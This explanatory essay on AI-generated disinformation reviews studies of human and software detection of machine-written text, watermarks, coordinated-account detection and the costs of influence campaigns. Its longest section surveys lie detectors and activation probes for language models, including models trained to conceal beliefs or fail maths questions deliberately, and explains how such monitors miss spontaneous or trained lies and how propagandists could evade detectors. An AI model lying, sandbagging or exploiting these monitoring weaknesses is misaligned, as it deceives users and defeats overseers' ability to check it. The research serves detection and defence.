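Participants were more likely to suspect that a machine had written a story when the story was false. Perhaps they used believability as a clue to authorship, in which case readers will mostly mistake a model's true stories for human writing. Loth and colleagues suggest that someone could use such stories to build an account's credibility before posting a fabrication.

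Their participants also seemed to tire. Accuracy at recognising fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten texts to 60.9% over the third ten, while accuracy at telling human from machine writing stayed at around 56%. This comparison doesn't allow for people who dropped out, so it is only suggestive. It is also unclear whether familiarity with fake news helps. *Interrupting the Chain* found almost no correlation between familiarity and accuracy, but Loth and colleagues found a moderate one (0.35) in *Can Humans Tell?*, which used the same website. The second figure is weaker evidence about telling people from machines, because machines had written about 98% of the texts.

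Many other experiments have tested whether people can recognise machine-written text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only 2 of 24 results for text were statistically better than chance. This count slightly understates people's ability, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, not the number of judgements, which made it very hard for a small study to show a result better than chance. For example, two admissions raters identified machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but this didn't count as better than chance.

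The larger studies in the review are not encouraging, however. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of a story 66% of the time. In another, 565 Americans did no better than guessing when judging whether social media accounts were bots. In an experiment with 21 women, those who knew that their chat partner might be a machine were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning, as is usually the case for people scrolling through social media.

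Williams and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real influence operation. They had 13 models, released between 2019 and 2024, write news articles, account profiles, posts and replies for fictional election disinformation, and had other researchers write the same kinds of material by hand. Each of 2,340 people in Britain then judged a mix of human-written material and material from one model. Nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time, led by Llama 3 at 62%, even though participants saw 15 items at a time from the same model and could have noticed patterns in its writing. The models were least convincing when writing about a change to a local election date, passing 44% of the time on average, but that test also used different participants and a different mix of political views.

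Training people to spot machine-written text used to help very little. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes an experiment in which people did no better than chance at identifying GPT-3's text, and reached only 55% accuracy after studying guidelines and examples.

### Automated fact-checking

An automated fact-checker usually picks out a claim, searches for evidence, and has a model decide whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim. This works well for old falsehoods, and even the chatbots that Schlicht tested in 2024 endorsed almost none of them. Rewording an old hoax does little to hide it, since a model can match the meaning.

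New claims are harder to judge because there may be no evidence yet. Guo and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, which had no search tool and whose training data ended in October 2023. They asked it to rate the believability of later claims from 1 to 7 while simulating various Americans. When it reported some general knowledge of the topic, it rated true claims 1.27 points higher than false ones. When it reported no factual basis, the gap was 0.28 points.

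The briefing on persuasion strategies helped the model much more than it helped people, and widened this smaller gap to 1.66 points. The reminder that persuasion isn't proof of falsehood was important, because without it Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its ratings of true claims but not of false ones. A fact-checker like that would do harm, since a platform might use it to bury accurate news.

Both of these models are old, and a current model with web search would do much better on yesterday's national news. But a search finds only what somebody has published. Guo and colleagues note that human fact-checkers check claims one at a time and usually finish after a claim has spread. If a rumour about a school started this morning, a search may find only the rumour, and the model should then answer that it can't tell whether the rumour is true. It should give the same answer about a true story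 that one local reporter had just broken.

Some systems judge a text by its style without checking its claims against evidence. Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro (2026), in *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content*, tested a misinformation detector on Portuguese news. It was 93% accurate on text by people and 75% accurate on text by GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. People tended to write false news casually and angrily, while the models wrote it in a polished, upbeat tone. Accuracy may have dropped because the detector had learned to associate anger with falsehood and so missed false news written calmly.

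Even with better search, a fact-checker can't settle every case, because it can only be as certain as its evidence. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that people around the world still dispute many claims, and that the accepted answer to others has changed over time.

### How well software recognises machine-written text

Software is now much better than people at telling whether a machine wrote something. The simplest method, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes, uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word given the words before it. For a text of *n* words, the score is the average of their logarithms:

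score = (1/n) × Σ log P(word | earlier words)

Some detectors use a language model to score how predictable the words in a text are. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing, so a high score suggests that a machine wrote it. Other detectors are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. The company Pangram trains its detector on human texts paired with closely matching machine-written ones, so that the detector can't rely on topic to tell them apart.

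Good detectors are very accurate under favourable conditions. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 from recent models, and neither made a mistake. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors, and Pangram scored 0.982 and GPTZero 0.909. Another commercial product, Originality.ai, scored 0.897 and more often misclassified human text as machine-written.

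A general chatbot can now detect machine-written text about as well as Pangram, a specialised detector. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 36,000 documents averaging 751 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given one document at a time and simply asked who wrote it, caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones, the same share as Pangram's latest version. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the result hardly favours the company, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol performed about as well at a fourteenth of the price.

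Machine-written text is easy to identify if it is long, in English, and straight from a well-known model, but propaganda may be none of these. When a model had rewritten or polished a person's text, the leading models in Desai and colleagues' test detected this only 77% to 81% of the time. Some of these edits were tiny, so a miss was often excusable, but an operation could easily use a model in this way to translate or improve its staff's writing.

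New models cause a worse problem because detectors trained on earlier versions can miss their text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and had 23 model versions rewrite them. They trained their own detectors and set each to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on the same version it was tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. One trained only on the same company's earlier versions usually caught more than 85%, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. These two versions also differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary, which suggests that the detectors had largely learned the words typical of each generation.

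When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors side by side, the detectors together caught nearly every rewrite but also wrongly flagged about one human abstract in eight. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Desai and colleagues tested a later version of Pangram, which may do better.

Social media posts are even harder to classify because they contain so little text. Dawkins and colleagues gave GPTZero equal numbers of tweets by people and by GPT-4o, and it classified 94.5% of them correctly. When they used a private version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on real tweets, GPTZero's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Even a detector trained on that version's output, which no outsider would have, reached only 71.6%. People were 61% accurate with the ordinary model and 54% with the adapted one. GPTZero has probably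 improved since this 2025 study, but tweets are still too short to provide much evidence.

If people write ten million posts a day on a platform and a detector wrongly flags just 0.01% of them, it makes a thousand false accusations daily. That rate comes from long documents, so the real number for posts would probably be higher. Moderators could also act on a detector's less certain results to catch edited text, but this would cause more false alarms. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false alarms rose about tenfold when researchers counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results.

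Correctly flagging a text as written by a model doesn't show that anybody meant to deceive. Dawkins and colleagues note that many people use models to write clearly in a language they don't speak well.

Detection may be more useful for tracing a text to its source. In Desai and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. An investigator could take such a text to the developer, who may be able to find the account that requested it. For eight other developers, no model they tested was right more than 35% of the time, and texts from Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, were usually mistaken for Claude's. The method is therefore weakest for many downloadable models, whose developers have no log to search anyway.

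### Watermarks

A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text so that software can recognise it later. A model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words. In a simple scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, with a new division for every word, and the program slightly favours green. Readers notice nothing. Anyone with the key can count the green words, *g*, in a text of *n* words and work out how surprising the count is:

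z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Ordinary text is about half green. If 140 words out of 200 are green, z is 5.7, and an unmarked text would reach that by chance about once in a hundred million times. A 20-word post with the same proportion has 14 green words and a z of only 1.8, and about one unmarked post in 17 would match it. A watermark can therefore be nearly conclusive for an article but almost useless for a short post. Thorough rewriting also weakens the watermark by replacing the words that carry the pattern.

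A program adds the watermark as it picks each word. The developer of a hosted model controls this program and can watermark every answer. People who download open weights use their own software to pick the words, and the developer can't make that software favour green words. The developer could try to train the preference into the weights, but users can alter those too. A text without a watermark may therefore come from a person, from a hosted model whose developer doesn't use watermarks, or from a model on somebody's laptop.

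In both papers, Loth and colleagues favour a different kind of mark, a cryptographic record that a publisher attaches to content when creating it. Readers could then confirm that an article really came from the newspaper named at the top. Only honest publishers have to take part, so the method doesn't depend on liars cooperating. The record does not show that the article is true, and *Interrupting the Chain* describes both watermarks and such records as ideas that still need testing.

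### Finding accounts that work together

Investigators can't detect coordination from a single text, so they have to compare many. *TeleTwin* (2026) tests whether software can still detect a campaign when a model rewords its message for each account. It uses a simulation of Telegram channels during a crisis, in which the researchers knew which channels belonged to a campaign. Software that looked for identical text found every copied-and-pasted campaign, but it scored between 0.36 and 0.53 on reworded posts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

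Software that compared the meaning of posts did much better. When the researchers set it to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels, as long as each campaign channel pushed its story four times a day. So rewording alone doesn't hide a busy campaign, because its channels still have to repeat the same point.

Quieter campaigns are harder to separate from people who simply agree with one another. To catch them, the researchers would have had to use settings that flagged some political communities far more than others. During the crisis, a cruder detector based on vocabulary flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels but 8% of Palestinian and other Arab ones. Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining the text with other evidence, such as how often an account posts and which accounts it acts together with.

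## Whether the model itself gives the lie away

Text detectors and watermarks can at best show that a machine wrote something, not whether it is true. A *lie detector* tests the model instead of the text. It uses the model's further answers, or its internal activity, to judge whether the model has just lied. It needs no evidence about the claim itself, so it could in principle work on a false story that no fact-checker has looked at, as long as the model could have given the right answer.

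In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 "Did you just lie?" after it had lied, and its answers never acknowledged the lie. Its answers to other follow-up questions were consistent with the lie in more than 80% of cases. Researchers have therefore turned to two less direct methods: asking the model questions unrelated to the lie, and measuring what happens inside the model.

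### Unrelated questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues built their detector in four steps:

1. They had GPT-3.5 answer questions that it normally got right, sometimes honestly and sometimes under an instruction to lie, until they had 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers.
2. After each answer they asked a yes-or-no question, noted the reply, wound the conversation back to the original answer and asked the next question. They used the same 48 questions every time, whatever the lie was about.
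3. They turned the replies into a list of 48 ones and zeros.
4. They fitted a logistic regression to 70% of these lists and kept the rest for testing. This standard statistical method gives each question a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.

If x₁ to x₄₈ are the replies (1 for yes, 0 for no), w₁ to w₄₈ are the weights and b is a constant, the formula is:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈))

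Half of the questions are about lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Models that had just lied often answered yes to that question. Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other fourteen have no right answer. They include a request to pick randomly between yes and no, and a question in an invented language.

Detectors are usually judged by their AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. This detector's AUC was close to 1 on new questions, and 0.98 when the model lied about only one topic, which is probably what a careful deceiver would have it do. Without retraining, the detector had an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 on four versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had fine-tuned to lie, and 0.80 and 0.88 on two small open-weight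 models that they instructed to lie.

The detector did worse when nobody had told the model to lie. It scored 0.76 on role-played scenes in which lying would help, such as selling a phone with a poor battery. The detector scored 0.42, which is worse than chance, when a model went along with a user's mistaken guess. A version that used the probabilities of yes and no instead of the replies scored 0.74 on these cases.

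Pacchiardi and colleagues don't fully understand why nonsense questions reveal a lie. The best clue is that the detector's score closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers (correlations of 0.84 to 0.96). When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answer with a false one, the score stayed low. The detector could also miss a lie if the model was later told to answer truthfully. It therefore seems to measure whether a model is likely to keep lying, which makes it better suited to detecting a chatbot with ongoing instructions to deceive than a single false article.

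### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. A language model passes text through dozens of layers, and each layer turns every word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers collect lies and honest answers, label them, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer, often averaged over the whole answer. They then find the weights that best separate the lies from the honest answers:

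score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This is the same logistic regression as before, with thousands of activations in place of 48 replies. The researchers choose a threshold, and any score above it counts as an alarm.

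The weights will reflect whatever distinguishes the labelled lies from the labelled honest answers, and that difference may have nothing to do with lying. The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal.

### When the lies are of another kind

Many researchers use Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open-weight models that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe how it labels an instructed lie. The user asks whether a statement is true or false, and a separate instruction tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. An answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive, the answer is wrong, and the model otherwise judges that statement correctly.

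Goyal and colleagues trained probes on instructed lies from four models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. With the most data and the fullest access to the models, the probes averaged an AUC of 0.99 on further instructed lies but only 0.67 on other kinds of lies. Training on more instructed lies generally lowered the AUC on other kinds slightly, perhaps because the probes became too specialised.

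Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested a probe on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 3.1. They also trained a separate probe on examples of each kind, to see how well any probe could do. These are the AUC scores:

| Kind of lie | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Making false claims about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
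| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to keep dangerous knowledge from a user | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The comparison is rough, because the probes in the last column used activations taken after a follow-up question. But the activations clearly contained information about each kind of lie, and a probe trained on other lies often failed to detect it. A score of 0.13 means the probe nearly always rated the honest answer as the more deceptive one.

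The third row is less reliable than the others. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a model review lies of the same kind from Llama 3.3. The reviewing model's answers differed from the benchmark's answer key for 34% of the supposed lies, so some of those may have been correct answers.

Lies that nobody asked for are also harder to detect than instructed ones. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained a probe on instructed lies from Llama 3.1. The probe separated other instructed lies from honest answers perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.92 on lies the model told because the situation rewarded them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Its detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of a smaller Llama model's spontaneous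 lies and 2% of a larger one's. Many of these lies were subtle. In one, the model admitted a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful answer.

The results so far are fairly encouraging for detecting disinformation, because propagandists tell the model to lie, and instructed lies are easy to detect. But the near-perfect scores may be misleading, because in many of these experiments only the lying answers come with an instruction to deceive. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

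von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, removed this clue. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, among them a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then placed a character's false answer and a true answer after the same description of the character, and tested whether earlier probes could tell the answers apart. On Llama 3.3, the AUC of one probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

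In another test, they told the model to answer in square brackets, and put the wrong answer in square brackets and the right one in round brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because it followed the instruction. This is a serious fault in a detector of instructed lies, because such lies always follow an instruction.

Better training examples seem to correct the fault. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on questions where the instruction demanded a false answer. It scored 0.98 on the characters played by Llama 3.3 and at least 0.90 on all three models. The researchers expect that other misleading clues are still undiscovered.

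### A test on 31 models

Most of this evidence comes from a few models, several of them now old. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, pairing each question with one instruction that encouraged honesty and one that encouraged lying. They wrote 64 instructions of each type, including direct orders, pressure and role-play. Half the lying instructions also told the model to keep up the lie under questioning. The test set, Varied Deception, has about 5,000 samples.

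They developed a detector, Did-You-Lie, that asks the model whether it lied in its last message and applies a probe to the activations at the word "yes" or "no". The score depends on the activations, not the word, so the detector can still flag a lie that the model denies. They set the threshold so that it would flag 1% of ordinary answers.

Cooney and colleagues report results as balanced accuracy:

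balanced accuracy = (share of lies caught + share of honest answers passed) / 2

A detector that calls every answer honest scores 0.5, however rare lies are. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, its ordinary accuracy would be 99.9%, even though it caught no lies.

On Varied Deception, Did-You-Lie had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, with individual models ranging from 0.68 to 0.93. An ordinary probe scored 0.84, and Pacchiardi and colleagues' method of asking unrelated questions scored 0.81, so the three performed about equally well. All of them tended to work better on more capable models, which is encouraging because those models might have been better at hiding their lies. But when von Klinski and colleagues gave Did-You-Lie true and false answers after the same character description, its AUC on Llama 3.3 was only 0.33. Some of its success on Varied Deception may therefore also come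 from detecting the instruction.

A fourth detector was another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the conversation and the tested model's written reasoning but not the instruction to lie. Its balanced accuracy was at least 0.95 for about half of the tested models, but 0.53 for Llama 3.3, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers. Models that reason in writing presumably often write down that they are about to lie.

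The results were much worse for models that lied because of their training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a policy of failing maths questions in English. Compared with the scores on Varied Deception for the same models before this training, Did-You-Lie fell from 0.81 to 0.65, the ordinary probe from 0.85 to 0.52, and the unrelated questions from 0.85 to 0.50. The model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

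This matters for misuse because anyone with open weights can train a model to lie without instructing it each time. How much it matters is unclear, because Pacchiardi and colleagues easily detected models fine-tuned to lie, but those models lied about ordinary facts, while the newer ones lied about themselves. The unrelated questions also failed (0.51) when a model was instructed to tell the lie about gender, so the subject of the lie may have mattered more to that method than the training. Training does seem to have lowered the score for Did-You-Lie, since it scored 0.85 on the instructed version.

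Results also depend heavily on the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies in one test while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73%.

### What a million replies would look like

Varied Deception contains similar numbers of lies and honest answers, but a company's real traffic would contain far fewer lies. If a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 raises false alarms on 1% of honest answers, it catches 65% of lies, because the average of 65% and 99% is 82%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one reply in 1,000 is a lie and the company checks a million replies:

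| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |
| Honest replies | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Only 650 of the 10,640 alarms are right, or about 6%. Staff would have to read about 16 conversations to find one lie. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.065% while it still caught as many lies.

The detector would be far more useful for accounts that the company already suspected. If one in ten of the replies to those accounts were lies, about 88% of the alarms would be right. The company could also count alarms per account. An ordinary account with 100 replies would set off about one alarm, while an account that had ordered 100 lies would set off about 65. Fewer than one ordinary account in ten million would reach ten alarms if false alarms were random, but they would cluster in the accounts of honest users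 who ask for false statements all day.

### Are instructed lies the wrong thing to study?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that instructed lies are a poor stand-in for strategic deception, in which an AI system misleads people to further an objective of its own. They want to detect strategic deception, which worries many safety researchers, and they see three problems with using simpler lies as examples of it.

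First, a simple lie may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers in response to a trigger may be more like a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before than like a poker player who bluffs. The dog may have no idea what its owner will conclude, whereas the poker player is thinking about the opponent's beliefs.

Second, the model may treat the situation as fiction. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described the agent's ramrod posture and racing adrenaline, as a novelist might, so it is unclear whether the model was trying to deceive anybody.

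Third, an instruction may change what the model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think it may be more accurate to call that a changed belief than a lie.

They leave open whether detectors trained on simple lies will fail on strategic ones, because nobody has enough clear examples of strategic deception to find out. Their warning is convincing for AI systems with goals of their own, and the poor results on models trained to conceal things give it some support.

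Whether a model has its own intention to deceive matters much less when someone asks it for a falsehood. When a propagandist orders a false story about a vaccine, the intention to deceive is the propagandist's, so a detector should catch the lie the model was told to write. It makes no difference to a parent who reads the story whether the model wrote it by reflex or as role-play. Smith and colleagues discuss known falsehoods as a broader target for detectors, and expect examples to be much easier to produce.

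But a lie detector looks for statements the model knows to be false, which seriously limits its use against disinformation. Smith and colleagues wouldn't expect a detector to catch a mistake about an event that happened after the model's training ended, since the model has no knowledge that conflicts with it. If a user presents an invented explosion as this morning's news, the model may write it up without lying. Lie detectors are therefore least useful against newly invented claims, which are also the hardest for fact-checkers.

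### Who can run the test

A company that hosts a model can use all of these methods because it can store the request, the reply and any written reasoning, record the activations, and rewind a copy of the conversation to ask follow-up questions. Running probes on all traffic takes little compute because, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains, they reuse the model's internal features, so a second model doesn't have to read the whole output.

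Each probe works on only one model, however, and somebody has to decide what it should flag. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that applies a fixed policy on hacking, and says that extending the method to other harms would require suitable training data, clear policies and new tests. A clear policy on falsehood would be hard to write. In the most obvious cases the company doesn't need a probe, because the user's instruction to lie is in the log. A probe would help most when users present a familiar hoax as fact or hide what they want the text for.

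Someone chatting with a suspicious account has much less information. Pacchiardi and colleagues designed a method for this person that needs no activations. However, it requires rewinding the conversation 48 times to ask the questions, which is possible with some online services but not with a stranger on social media. They suggested asking the questions one after another instead, but didn't test this. The account's owner could also answer the questions personally.

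Someone who finds an article on a website has only its text, without the question that prompted it or labelled examples from the same model. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on text alone that reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model, but these used the question as well as the answer, and up to 3,000 such examples.

A reader with technical skills could download an open-weight model, run the article through it and apply a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. This would show whether the article conflicts with what that model learned in training, regardless of who wrote it. It would be a form of automated fact-checking, with the same weakness on new claims. Pacchiardi and colleagues' method of asking unrelated questions would probably not help, because their detector scored low when they put false answers into a truthful model's conversation.

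When a propagandist runs a private copy of a model, only the propagandist can run a lie detector on it, and they have no reason to. Researchers may have the same weights, and most of the probe studies were possible only because developers had released weights. But researchers don't have the propagandist's requests or the activations from those runs, and the propagandist may have altered the model.

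Even a company with full access would have trouble telling fiction from deception. If a playwright asks for a speech by a flat-earther, the speech meets the definition of an instructed lie. Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately count such statements as lies, even when they fit the character, because readers are exposed to the same false content either way. Their probe did worst on fictional characters, such as a wizard from Harry Potter, but even a perfect version would flag the playwright's speech as reliably as a propagandist's article. Smith and colleagues point out that actors and novelists also knowingly say false things, but expect the audience to know that it is fiction. The company can't learn from the activations what the user will tell the audience.

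## Whether cheap text means wide reach

A false story that evades detection does no harm if nobody reads it. Language models make such stories cheaper to write, but whether the models also bring in more readers depends on a campaign's other costs and on what people do with the posts they see.

### The forecast

Goldstein and colleagues made the most detailed early forecast. They organised it with the ABC scheme used by disinformation researchers, which covers actors (who runs a campaign), behaviour (how they run it) and content (what they publish).

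| | Expected change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More groups run campaigns, and firms that sell propaganda for hire become more important | Writing costs less, and firms that automate it can undercut the others |
| Behaviour | Campaigns grow, testing messages on several platforms gets cheaper, and new tactics appear, such as chatbots that work on one person at a time | A model can write a new version of a message almost instantly |
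| Content | Messages become more convincing and campaigns harder to discover | A model makes fewer cultural mistakes than a foreign writer and needn't copy and paste |

Some of these changes would prevent mistakes that exposed earlier campaigns. The Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, published articles under the names of invented journalists. It began to plagiarise one invented journalist's articles in another's, and an editor who had received one of the articles noticed and started asking questions. A model could have written each article from scratch in seconds, so the front would not have needed to copy.

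Goldstein and colleagues also pointed to small trials that had already taken place. In 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation in Idaho on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and volunteers couldn't tell them from comments written by people. Another researcher trained a model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to publish more than 30,000 new posts there. Other researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators over 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. The legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, with no detectable difference on others.

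Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful, but described most of the specific changes they forecast as possibilities.

### The objection that lies were already cheap

Meta's LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, a week after the company had started giving it to selected researchers. Many people expected a flood of disinformation, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023) that disinformation already cost very little to produce, so making it even cheaper would not change much.

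As evidence, they pointed out that models only slightly weaker than LLaMA had been free to download for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use apart from one research study. It seemed unlikely that such use had gone unnoticed, because people had quickly noticed students cheating, a science fiction magazine overwhelmed by machine-written submissions, and a university sending a machine-written condolence message after a shooting.

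That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a student who hands in a machine-written essay is hiding from one teacher, while a state propagandist may have whole departments working on concealment. Narayanan and Kapoor found this objection implausible, because software can recognise machine-written text fairly well in bulk, and anyone who worked hard enough to evade it might find it cheaper to write by hand. They also proposed that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still missing after a few months. Such reports did eventually appear, and by February 2026 OpenAI had been publishing them for two years.

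But the argument about cost could hold even if propagandists use the technology every day, because they may gain little if writing was never what held them back. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that spammers, for example, have less trouble writing emails than finding the few people who will fall for them. (They withdrew their citation of a paper claiming that scammers write implausible emails on purpose to find those people, after a researcher who had done fieldwork on scammers objected.) The bottleneck most often proposed for propaganda is distribution, meaning everything it takes to get a post in front of readers who might care about it.

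### What free writing saves

Suppose, as an invented example, that a campaign spends $2 writing a post and $8 getting it in front of readers. If a model writes the post for free, the total falls from $10 to $8, a saving of only 20%. Suppose also that $5 of the $8 pays for running the accounts and answering replies, while the other $3 goes on things the campaign has to buy, such as advertising and replacements for banned accounts. The saving is much larger if software also does most of the work of running the accounts and answering replies.

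| Cost per post | People do everything | A model writes the posts | Software also runs the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Running accounts and replying | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Advertising and new accounts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Posts for a budget of 1,000 | 100 | 125 | 250 |

The argument about distribution is strong against a program that only writes, but much weaker against one that also does the campaign's other work. Even with the second kind of program, each post costs at least 3 units, so the same budget covers at most 333 posts. Publishing 2.5 times as many posts also may not bring 2.5 times as many readers, because the same followers may see all of them and ignore most.

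The split between the cost of writing a text and the cost of placing it also varies a lot between channels. Sending a comment to a public consultation costs almost nothing, and officials are supposed to read what arrives. If writing costs 2 units and sending costs 0.1, free writing saves 95% of the total. The trials that Goldstein and colleagues described all used open channels like this, since legislators have public email addresses and a post on 4chan needs no followers. They are good evidence that cheap text can swamp a channel open to everybody, but they provide little evidence about a platform like X, where an account with no followers can post all day without anyone noticing.

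### A cost estimate for propagandists

The 2 and the 8 are made up, and solid figures are scarce because covert campaigns don't publish their spending. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated the cost of the writing, using short social media posts as the example. The wages and quotas came from press reports about Russian operations, which had paid between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and expected between 5 and 25 posts an hour. Musser repeatedly drew a wage and a quota at random from these ranges and got an average cost of 44 cents per post, with extremes of 6 cents and $1.91.

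A model can write a post for a cent or two, so a campaign that published everything unread would obviously save nearly the whole 44 cents. Musser thought most campaigns would want a person to check each post first. Let w be the hourly wage and L the number of posts a person writes in an hour. Let α be how many times faster a person can generate and check a post than write one, p the share of the model's posts that are good enough to use, and c the cost of running the model for one post. Using the model is cheaper when

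(w / αL + c) / p < w / L

The left side is the cost of generating and checking one post, divided by the usable share p because rejected posts cost money too. Since the generation cost c is tiny, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. Someone who can check five posts in the time it takes to write one (α = 5) saves money if more than one in five is usable.

If a handwritten post costs 44 cents, a checker works five times as fast as a writer, and running the model costs 1 cent per post, each generated post costs 9.8 cents to produce and check. If three in four are usable, a usable post costs about 13 cents, 70% less than a handwritten one. If only one in four is usable, it costs about 39 cents, a saving of about 11%.

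Musser's own break-even point, averaged over 10,000 random draws, was also about one usable post in four, with a 95% range from 12% to 51%. If three in four were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, with a range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Operations linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each posted more than 10 million times from accounts that Twitter exposed between 2018 and 2021, although some of the Saudi posts were automated quotations from the Quran.

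The least certain number is α. Musser took its range, from 2 to 10, from studies of programmers who use AI to complete code, because nobody had timed propagandists at work. The wage figures come from a handful of reports about one country. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any improvement in quality. Models also write short posts far more reliably now than in 2023, when the calculation was made, so the saving on writing is probably near the top of the range or beyond it.

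Language models save money only on the writing, and Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing the content. If writing makes up a fifth of a campaign's costs, as in the example above, a 70% saving on writing reduces the total cost by 14%. That saving is useful but modest, and some propagandists may not bother with it. Musser suggests that a government office whose importance depends on its number of staff has little reason to replace them.

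The same cost model estimates how much a developer can achieve by banning accounts. Musser assumed that each ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of somebody's time, which costs the propagandist $6.84 on average. If the propagandist's only alternative were writing by hand, the developer would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make its model not worth using. But if there is an open model that is 90% as reliable, even the best monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign, because the propagandist would switch to the open model. Very few propagandists would gain from building their own model. If it cost $4.6 million to train, as GPT-3 did, it would pay off only after about 410 million posts, assuming the alternative was a cheaply adapted open model.

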